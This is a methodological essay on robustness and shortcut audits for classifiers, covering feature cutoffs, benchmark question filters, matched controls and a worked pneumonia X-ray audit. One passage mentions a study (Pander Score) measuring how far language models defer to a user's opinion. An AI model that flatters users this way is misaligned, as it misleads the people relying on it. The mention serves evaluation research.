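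With only four features, an average overlap of 0.778 is what we would expect if two models agreed on the top feature and picked their other two at random from the remaining three. The spread that Mahdian and colleagues report, 0.157, also matches random picking. Apart from the top feature, then, the lists agreed no better than chance, and using a separate top-three list for each model would have tested the models on different settings for no good reason.

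A shared ranking avoids this problem, but which models perform better can still depend on how many features the experimenter removes. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) ranked the features in each of twelve datasets by their correlation with the label and used that ranking for every model. Features were removed by rank or at random, and each was replaced with its average in the training data, or with its most common value if it was categorical.

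When 20% of the features were removed from the two-class datasets, NODE, a neural network for tables, lost 0.9% of its accuracy, and TabLLM, a language model adapted to tables, lost 2.2%. When 80% were removed, NODE lost 10.9% and TabLLM lost 6.6%. Which model seems more robust therefore depends on the share of features removed.

At the far end of such a curve, every feature has been replaced by its average, so all rows look the same and a model gives the same answer for each. NODE lost 17.9% at that point, and LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, lost 35.3%. Neither model had any information left to use, so the difference can come only from their original accuracy and from the answer each gives for an average row.

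Researchers also choose how to rank the features. Cheng and colleagues compared four ranking methods and found agreement coefficients between 0.49 and 0.61, which they call high. A coefficient of 0.5 means that two rankings order a quarter of feature pairs differently. The measure they chose, plain correlation, would rank a suppressor last even if a model depends on it heavily.

### Averaging over all cutoffs

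*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) examines a popular score computed by removing features from the most to the least important and averaging the fall in the model's output over every cutoff. Researchers mostly use it to judge whether an explanation ranks the features correctly, and they treat a larger average fall as better.

Their example has two linear models with four yes-or-no features, all set to 1. The first model gives the features weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so both outputs start at 1. Removing the features one at a time, largest weight first, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90. Both explanations rank the features correctly, but the second appears better because its model relies mostly on one feature. A reader who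 took a small fall as a sign of robustness would prefer the first model for the same reason.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The limits come from trying every order of removal for that model and input. The number of orders grows very quickly with the length of the text, so the researchers also offer an approximate search. After normalising, both linear models score 1, as they should. The correction matters in practice because, on one dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. Normalising also changed the rankings of models. The researchers found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared raw scores across models.

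The normalised score is an improvement for judging explanations, but it would be a poor measure of robustness because it is designed to remove the difference between a model that depends on one feature and one that depends on many.

### Filtering out questions that need no image

In the Mirage study, Asadi and colleagues apply a cutoff to questions instead of features. Models can answer many medical questions without the image, so Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Each candidate model answers the whole benchmark without images, and the filter drops every question that any candidate got right. The candidates then answer the remaining questions with the images.

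They tried it with three models from 2025 on the benchmarks MedXpertQA-MM, MicroVQA (questions about microscope images) and MMMU-Pro (questions from 30 academic subjects). The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
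| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that answers the models found without looking at the images had partly inflated the original rankings. The new orders depend on about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro, so neither is secure. But GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro, which is harder to attribute to noise.

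### Lucky guesses and scores below chance

Some of the discarded questions do need the image, because a model can be right by luck. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of them, and the filter would drop those. With four options, as in this version of MMMU-Pro, it would drop 58%. The filter removed 74% to 77%, so luck doesn't explain all of the removals, but it could explain a large part. Adding candidate models makes this worse. With ten models guessing, the filter would remove 89% of a five-option benchmark even if every question needed the image.

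On MicroVQA, the sets of questions that the three models answered correctly without images overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, which suggests that the questions don't divide neatly into those that leak the answer and those that don't. GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 468 and Gemini 3 Pro 335. If each had been right on a random set of that size, the filter would have left about 219 questions, and it left 240. The overlap was larger on the other two benchmarks, where the filter left 514 and 428 questions, compared with about 354 and 251 for random sets.

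GPT-5.1's filtered score on MicroVQA also looks odd, because at 15.4% it is below chance. Asadi and colleagues list the benchmark's options as A to E, which would put chance at 20%. *MicroVQA* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, gives 22.0% for random guessing, so some questions probably have only four options. GPT-5.1 got 37 of 240 questions right, when guessing should produce about 48 to 53 right answers. Even if chance is 20%, guessing would produce a score this low only about one time in twenty.

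The way the questions were selected is a better explanation. The filter kept only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so on all 240 it was wrong again whenever it repeated its answer with the image. A model that ignored images and never changed its answers would score zero on questions filtered this way, however many options they had. GPT-5.1 could therefore score below chance even if it made some real use of the images.

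The filter also discards much of the evidence that a model uses images. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, 185 more than without, so at least 185 of its answers changed from wrong to right. The filter kept only 37 of those questions and dropped the others because one of the Gemini models had been right without the image.

The comparison would look different if each model answered, with images, only the questions it had got wrong without them. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 would then score at least 32%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 34% and Gemini 3 Pro at least 54%. These separate lists would differ in difficulty, which is a reason to prefer the shared filter, but one model's lucky guess would not count against another. Asadi and colleagues warn that filtered scores are relative to the set of candidate models and don't apply to models outside it.

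Filtering can also bias a comparison against the models used to build the filter. MicroVQA's developers had language models rewrite questions until GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet no longer answered them correctly. GPT-4o led Gemini 1.5 Pro by 79.7% to 79.1% before the rewriting and trailed it by 46.8% to 51.1% afterwards. The developers acknowledge a small bias against the models they used. The bias was not uniform, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost a slightly smaller share of its accuracy than Pixtral-Large, which was not used in the rewriting.

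The filter would depend less on luck if, for example, it dropped a question only when a model got it right in four runs with the options in a different order each time. A guesser would get all four right on 0.16% of five-option questions, so three guessers would remove about 0.5% of the benchmark instead of 49%.

### Counting only the questions a model first solved

Filters can also work in the other direction, keeping only questions that a model answered correctly before the perturbation. Without such a rule, a model that consistently fails can appear robust. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from a benchmark on financial tables that measures robustness by how little a model's score on each question varies. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest robustness score of the 14 models tested, 0.63,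 with an accuracy of 4%.

It is less obvious how to count the solved questions. In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave three models multiple-choice algebra quizzes, then repeated each question with its options in three other orders. They call an answer robust only if the model is right all four times.

| Model | Right on the original | Right all four times | Points lost | Share of solved questions kept |
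|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 74.3% | 45.9% | 28.4 | 62% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 57.8% | 36.3% | 21.6 | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8% | 20.3% | 24.5 | 45% |

Qwen2-Math is the least robust when measured by points lost. When losses are measured as a share of the questions each model first solved, it does about as well as OLMo-2, and Llama-3 is clearly the worst. But more of a weaker model's first-round successes come from guessing, and a lucky guess is seldom repeated in all three later rounds. If each question has four options and the models guess whenever they can't solve one, Qwen2-Math is again last, keeping about 70% of the answers it first got without guessing, compared with 76% for Llama-3 and 82% for OLMo-2.

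Conditioning on each model's own successes also means testing the models on different questions. Suppose a weak model solves 40 easy questions and still solves 36 of them (90%) after rewording. A strong model solves the same 40 and another 40 hard ones. After rewording, it still solves 38 of the easy questions and 26 of the hard ones, or 64 of 80 (80%). The weak model looks more robust, but on the 40 questions that both solved, the strong model still solves 95% after rewording, compared with 90% for the weak model. This is likely to happen often, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a dataset explained 92% of the variation in its consistency.

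Comparing models only on the questions they all solved corrects for this. Geirhos and colleagues did so when they built their cue-conflict pictures from images that all four networks had classified correctly. But this restriction excludes every question the weakest model failed, so the comparison covers only easy ones.

A paper can often report results both on each model's own usable prompts and on the prompts usable for every model. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far language models defer to a user's opinion, had to exclude some replies, so the usable prompts differed between models. A second analysis of eight leading models used only the prompts that were usable for all eight, 2,434 of 5,001 in one format and 940 of 1,894 in the other. The rankings barely changed, which is good evidence that the exclusions had not produced them.

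The number of perturbations applied to each problem can act as a hidden cutoff. In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition, entrants predict whether a model's correct answer to a mathematics problem will survive perturbations of the problem. The organisers label only problems that the model always solves in their original form. They label a problem robust if accuracy falls by at most 10 points under every type of perturbation, label it spurious if accuracy falls by at least 25 points under at least one type, and leave out the rest. A problem that undergoes more types of perturbation therefore has more chances to be labelled spurious.

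Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) show in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* how this may change a comparison. Easier problems in the competition set tended to be more robust, and ease predicted robustness with an area under the ROC curve of 0.88. In another set of mathematics problems the area was 0.35, so the relationship was reversed. One type of rewriting determined most of the labels in that second set, and the set's makers had applied it to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. Among the 39 problems that were never rewritten this way, easier problems again tended to be more robust. However, Ishraq and colleagues selected those 39 after seeing the reversal, and the competition set has just 34 labelled cases for the small models, so the uneven rewriting is only a plausible explanation for the reversal.

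### Confident pictures in the texture study

The texture study by Burgert and colleagues has two cutoffs of its own: a 0.5 probability threshold for a correct answer, and a preference for pictures that a ResNet50 had classified confidently. Because of the threshold, a perturbation that lowers the probability of a correct answer below 0.5 counts as a loss of accuracy, even if the network still ranks that answer first. They therefore also tried counting the network's top answer regardless of its probability. This raised the scores after local shuffling from 0.28 to 0.36 for the standard ResNet50, from 0.62 to 0.67 for the modern ResNet50, and from 0.65 to 0.75 for ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN. The order stayed the same, but ConvNeXtV2's lead over the modern ResNet50 grew from 3 points to 8.

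The choice of pictures may matter more. Some of the ResNet50's confidence must have been luck that any alteration would undo, so the choice could exaggerate how much ResNet50s lose compared with other networks. It could also hide a weakness, because pictures with very clear evidence can withstand more damage.

Burgert and colleagues also tested a standard ResNet50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories without limiting the test to confidently classified pictures. On average, it retained 24% of its accuracy after local shuffling, close to the 28% on the selected pictures. After the texture filter, it retained 62%, compared with 80% on the selected pictures. Some of this difference may come from the harder task, since telling dog breeds apart requires finer detail than telling dogs from cars. Local shape mattered more than texture in both tests, but texture appeared nearly twice as important in the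 full test because the filter removed 38% of the accuracy instead of 20%.

### What to report

Readers can't tell from a single cutoff whether another would have reversed the result, so researchers should publish accuracy and an estimated ceiling at every cutoff. For separate lists in the three-cue example, this takes only a few numbers: M scores 92.8% at cutoffs above 12.8 points, 80% between 12.8 and 7.8, and 50% below that. M therefore loses its lead over A only at cutoffs below 7.8 points, where M's ceiling is also 50%.

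Results for shared and separate lists belong side by side. Separate lists show how much performance each model loses when its own most important features fail, while a shared list shows how the models compare when the same features fail for all of them. If the two sets of results disagree, the features on each list usually explain why.

The data used to choose informative features should not also be used to measure how much accuracy falls when those features are perturbed. A feature can be chosen partly because shuffling it happened to do unusual damage on those examples, and measuring the fall on the same examples counts that luck again. Lee and colleagues ran their significance tests on cases the model had not seen in training, but a comparison of accuracy after perturbation needs a further set that was not used to choose the features. For question filters, one group of models can select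 the questions and another can answer them. The selectors' lucky guesses then shorten the test without lowering the scores of the models being compared.

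## Designing a perturbation experiment

Many of the results described so far are ambiguous because the experiment had no matched control or no estimate of the accuracy ceiling, and readers cannot add these afterwards. The steps below are for someone who has a trained classifier and labelled test data, and who suspects that the classifier relies on a particular shortcut feature.

### Step 1: State the suspicion

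Before running a perturbation experiment, the experimenter should write down the feature, the label it predicts, and whether that relation should hold where people will use the model. This comes first because no later result can determine whether the relation should hold, as the reversals in the three-cue example showed.

It helps to ask where the correlation comes from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by how people collected the data. A hospital's marker predicts pneumonia only because that hospital contributed more sick patients, so calling it a shortcut is fairly safe. The direction of the X-ray beam is harder to classify. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers for pleural effusion (fluid around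 the lungs) and notes that patients with severe effusion move less easily, so technicians more often X-ray them lying down, from front to back. That relation may hold at many hospitals, but it would weaken at one that X-rays most patients in bed, so the statement has to say where the classifier is meant to be used.

### Step 2: Choose the change

Choose removal if the feature may be missing in use, and reversal if it may point the other way and has a plausible opposite.

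Another option is to vary the feature without changing the correct label, and count how many answers change. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) does this by adding a patch to 9,000 photographs of things other than cars. The patch changed 33.5% of answers in a classifier that had learned it as a shortcut, compared with 1.2% in a matching clean model.

A model can pass tests that change only an irrelevant feature by ignoring the whole input that carries it. *PerturBot* (2026), which studies robots that act on camera images and instructions, therefore pairs changes that should not affect the action with changes that should. A robot picked a distracting object in 68% of trials after ordinary fine-tuning and in 20% after the new training method. With the new method, it still picked the same object in 90% of trials when told to. Removing the wrist camera also made a robot avoid the distractor more often,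 but it then found the instructed object in only 48% of trials. The matching test for a medical classifier is to erase the disease from the input and check whether the answer changes.

### Step 3: Check what the edit changed

Preprocessing may remove the edited feature before it reaches the network. In *Look at What Matters* (2026), researchers trained models to grade diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs containing an artificial marker that predicted severity. When they reversed a marker in the dark corner outside the retina, their own method's scores changed by at most 0.001, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the correct grades and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores barely changed because a mask removed everything outside the largest connected region of the picture, including the marker. With a cruder mask, the same trained models lost 0.25 on one dataset and 0.33 on another.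 The method also lost 0.26 and 0.20 when the marker was inside the retina. An auditor should therefore inspect the images as the network receives them, after any resizing, cropping and masking.

An edit can also change more than its target. Xing and colleagues use a generative model to redraw an X-ray as if the beam had come from the other direction. As measured by separate classifiers, the basic version of this model changed the apparent beam direction in 99.6% of images and preserved the patient's apparent sex in 94.8%, but preserved effusion status in only 72.6%. Errors by these classifiers probably explain part of the mismatch. But if some edits really add or remove fluid, an effusion classifier's output should change for those images.

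The measured success rate of an edit also depends on which classifier checks it. When six classifiers checked the same images for an edit meant to change the effusion, the rate ranged from 32% to 47%. It is safer to have people who know the subject inspect a sample.

### Step 4: Add a matched control

The control applies the same tool, at the same size, to something believed irrelevant. Gurram and colleagues erased lesions and made matching control edits elsewhere in the same image. They trained one model on the erased lesions without the control edits. When they edited healthy tissue with a tool not used in training, this model reported 43% of the lesions as absent, although all were intact. Adding control edits to the training data reduced this to 16%. The first model would look excellent in an experiment with no control, because it partly treated signs of editing as signs that the lesion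 was gone.

The location of the edit can matter too, so the team also edited a ring around the intact lesion, and in another test erased the lesion and pasted it back. With their main editing tool, a partly trained version of their model denied these shares of 143 lesions:

| Edit | Lesions denied |
|---|---|
| Same-shaped region elsewhere | 4.2% |
| Ring around the lesion | 7.7% |
| Lesion erased and pasted back | 7.0% |
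| Half of the lesion erased | 19.6% |
| Whole lesion erased | 86.7% |

Editing near the lesion can explain only a small part of the last figure. With a different tool, though, the ring raised denials from 12.6% to 20.3%, so a control for one tool does not validate another.

Xing and colleagues compared their redrawn X-rays with images they had flipped, shifted slightly or recoloured. Those changes are probably much milder than redrawing the whole image, so the control is not well matched. The result is still convincing because they made the same kind of edit for every classifier, and trained the classifiers on data with ten levels of correlation between beam direction and effusion. The share of changed answers rose from 11% with no correlation to 47% with the strongest, while the control stayed flat. The severity of the edit cannot explain that rise. An auditor with a single model can make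 a similar comparison by training a second model on balanced data.

### Step 5: Estimate the remaining signal

The experimenter can train a reference model on perturbed data, with as much data and tuning as the audited model had, or ask people to classify the perturbed inputs.

Human judges should not know the labels or which images were edited, and the experiment should include enough images to settle the question. Gurram and colleagues decided in advance to accept an editing tool only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of erased lesions that judges still saw stayed below 10%. With 36 images per tool, a tool failed if judges marked even one erased lesion as present.

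Comparing several existing models takes less work. Rubio and colleagues treat a drop in every model's performance as a sign of lost signal, and a drop in only some models' performance as a sign of a shortcut. In their fake-speech detectors, phone-line compression did similar harm across training methods, while the harm from added silence varied. This is a reasonable first guess, but models trained on the same data may share a shortcut, and disrupting it will then hurt all of them even though the signal is still there.

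### Step 6: Vary the strength and fix the analysis

A single perturbation strength may be too weak to reveal real reliance or so strong that every model fails. Using several strengths shows whether the damage grows with the amount of the feature removed. Trying more than one replacement value is also useful. Rubio and colleagues added silence as either digital zeros or white noise, and the most affected detector's cost rose by 64 and 66 times its clean value, respectively, so the choice of filler hardly mattered.

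Experimenters should write down the main comparison, the perturbation strengths, the informativeness cutoffs, the rule for excluding images and the smallest fall that would matter before seeing any results. With enough features and settings, one will show a large fall by chance. Gurram and colleagues kept a dated record of their rules and labelled each analysis as pre-specified, descriptive or post hoc. They also used a stricter significance threshold because they had 27 main comparisons.

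### Reading the pattern of results

In the table, a fall in the reference model means that a model trained and tested on perturbed data scores lower than a similar model trained and tested on the original data.

| Result | Best reading | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the reference model fall by similar amounts | The change removed signal | The model may also have relied on the feature; a poorly trained reference model would give the same pattern |
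| The model falls, but the reference model and the control do not | The model relied on the feature and did not use what remained | Whether that reliance was misplaced, which depends on step 1 |
| Neither falls | Accuracy does not depend on having the feature | The edit may have failed, or the model may still follow the feature when it conflicts with others |
| The model falls under reversal but not removal | The model follows the feature when it is present and can manage without it | The reversed inputs may look stranger than those with the feature removed |
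| The reference model falls, but the model does not | The model made little use of an informative feature | Whether it should have used it |
| The model falls as much under the control | The editing itself does the damage | Everything about the feature |

The easiest result to misread is one where accuracy falls under neither the edit nor the control. If the edit turns 80 right answers wrong and 80 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 160 answers depended on the edit. The report should give the number of changed answers alongside accuracy, for both the edit and the control.

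In the retinal study, a removal test alone would have missed a standard network's reliance on the corner marker. On the APTOS dataset, the network scored 0.80 with the marker as in training, 0.82 with it removed and 0.60 with it reversed.

On a second dataset, DDR, the corresponding scores were 0.80, 0.68 and 0.64, so removing the markers lowered the score there too. A standard network trained without markers scored 0.74 on DDR. If the two networks are otherwise comparable, about half of the 0.12 drop came from losing the information the markers had supplied, and the other half is the amount by which the network then scored below the one trained without markers.

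### A worked audit

Suppose a company has a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The training images came from hospitals A and B, which each print their own marker in a corner of the image. The company wants to sell the classifier to other hospitals, so we shouldn't expect the relation between marker and disease to hold in use.

The auditor takes 1,000 test images, one per patient, half of them with pneumonia. Hospital A supplied 80% of the pneumonia cases and 20% of the others, so the hospital marker predicts the correct label on 800 images. The auditor erases the marker and, as a control, erases a blank patch of the same size in the opposite corner. A reversal test swaps the two hospitals' markers, and its control erases each marker and pastes the same one back.

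| Test images | Accuracy | Turned wrong | Turned right | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | | | |
| Marker erased | 85.0% | 100 | 50 | 4.1 |
| Blank patch erased | 89.8% | 12 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Markers exchanged | 72.0% | 252 | 72 | 10.0 |
| Own marker pasted back | 89.9% | 14 | 13 | 0.2 |

The last column tests whether each fall could be luck. Every image appears both with and without the edit, so only the images whose result changed carry information about the difference. If an edit had no real effect on accuracy, a changed image would be as likely to turn right as to turn wrong. With b images turning wrong and c turning right, McNemar's test uses

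z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For the erased marker, z is 50 / √150, or about 4.1. Values above 2 or below −2 arise by chance about 5% of the time. The net fall is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.6 to 7.4. If 150 answers had become wrong and 100 had become right, the fall would still be 5 points, but z would be only 3.2 because more answers would have changed in both directions.

Next, the auditor trains two reference models with the same method. The first, trained on the original training images, scores 91% on the original test images. The second, trained on images without markers, scores 88% on the test images without markers. By the accuracy identity, 3 of the 5 points are loss of signal and 2 are new shortfall. The auditor then recalculates the new shortfall on thousands of random samples, each of 1,000 patients drawn from the test set with repeats allowed. The resulting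 95% interval, −0.2 to 4.2 points, includes zero, so the company could still argue that the marker had only supplied useful information.

On the original images, the classifier was right on 96% of those where the marker pointed to the correct label and 66% of those where it pointed to the wrong one. With the marker erased, it was right on 85% of both groups. If the second group had simply contained harder cases, the gap should have remained after the marker was erased.

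Exchanging the markers gives stronger evidence because a reversal leaves the ceiling unchanged, so the whole 18-point fall is new shortfall. Pasting each hospital's own marker back barely changed the score, which answers the company's possible objection that the exchanged images look odd. The second reference model still scores 88% after the exchanged markers are erased, so the lungs contain enough information to score far above 72%.

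The auditor can conclude that the classifier relies on the marker and, given the intended use, that the marker is a shortcut. At a third hospital with similar patients and no marker, the company should expect about 85% from the current classifier and 88% from one trained without markers.

### Where the paired test goes wrong

When few answers change, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, treating each changed answer as a coin flip. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) does this after suppressing neurons suspected of supplying memorised answers to mathematics problems. The language model's answers to 19 problems went from right to wrong, and the exact probability is 0.0000038, which matches 19 losses and no gains. But the model had originally answered every problem in that set correctly, so its answers could only get worse, and any disturbance that upset 19 of them would have looked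 just as significant. The experiment should also have included problems the model had got wrong, or an equally strong suppression of unrelated neurons.

The formula also assumes that the images are independent. If there are several X-rays per patient, the auditor should resample whole patients, as Gurram and colleagues did with cases and whole colonoscopy videos. The test covers only one trained model, so showing that a training method prevents shortcuts requires several training runs.

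### When the shortcut is unknown

When no particular shortcut is suspected, the first step is to look for candidates. Wang and colleagues provide a checklist for medical images that includes arrows and circles drawn on the picture, labels for the beam direction, and borders, colours or compression typical of one site. They suggest training a baseline on metadata alone and testing on sources left out of training. The baseline finds features that predict the label, but the audited model may not use them. A drop in performance at an unseen hospital shows that something did not transfer, but not what. This search adds to the list of comparisons and will still miss any shortcut that nobody listed.

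Some shortcuts are invisible to people. For instance, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot identify reliable signs. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare the audited model with one trained on data balanced by sex and one trained to predict sex. They divide heat maps from all three into regions and rank the regions by importance. If the audited model's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced model's ranking is, the audited model may be using sex as a shortcut.

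This method requires labels for sex, so it does not help with a wholly unknown attribute. It also has the weaknesses of heat maps and provides only correlational evidence. Achara and colleagues went further and weakened the suspect regions in test images, which improved accuracy for the worst-served group. It is safest to pick regions using one set of images and perturb them in another.

### When the feature cannot be edited alone

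Erasing part of an image can't change a patient's sex or a scanner's texture, but researchers can select images instead of editing them. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, test models on data in which every combination of label and nuisance attribute, such as the hospital, is equally common. In the invented audit, giving equal weight to the images where the marker was right and those where it was wrong lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%. But this compares different patients, who may differ in more than the marker. The result also depends heavily on the rarer group, which has only 200 images, so its 66% accuracy has a margin of error of about 6.6 points either way.

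Unedited images of the same patient with and without the feature avoid most of that problem, but they are scarce. They can also be used to check edited images. After Gurram and colleagues added unedited images to their small model's training, its evidence sensitivity gap on colonoscopy pairs from an unfamiliar hospital rose from 0.42 to 0.61.

Removal is especially risky when the suspected shortcut overlaps a core feature. Erasing a chest tube may also erase the edge of the collapsed lung behind it. Adding a tube to images without one disturbs less of the lung. In the retinal study, inserting the corner marker changed the standard network's grade on about a quarter of the images. Insertion can prove that a model responds to a feature, but it does not measure how much of the model's ordinary accuracy depends on that feature.

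Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Estimating the Sensitivity of Neural NLP Models to Spurious Features*, gave film reviews random labels and then altered some reviews in one class, for example by shuffling words or replacing letters with digits. Nothing else in the text could predict the label, so any success in telling the classes apart came from the alteration. When they altered every review in the class, all four types of model learned every alteration. Differences appeared mainly when they altered only a small share of reviews, down to one in a thousand. Because the experiment trains new models on a meaningless task, it measures how readily a type of model picks up a feature, not whether a model already in use relies on it.
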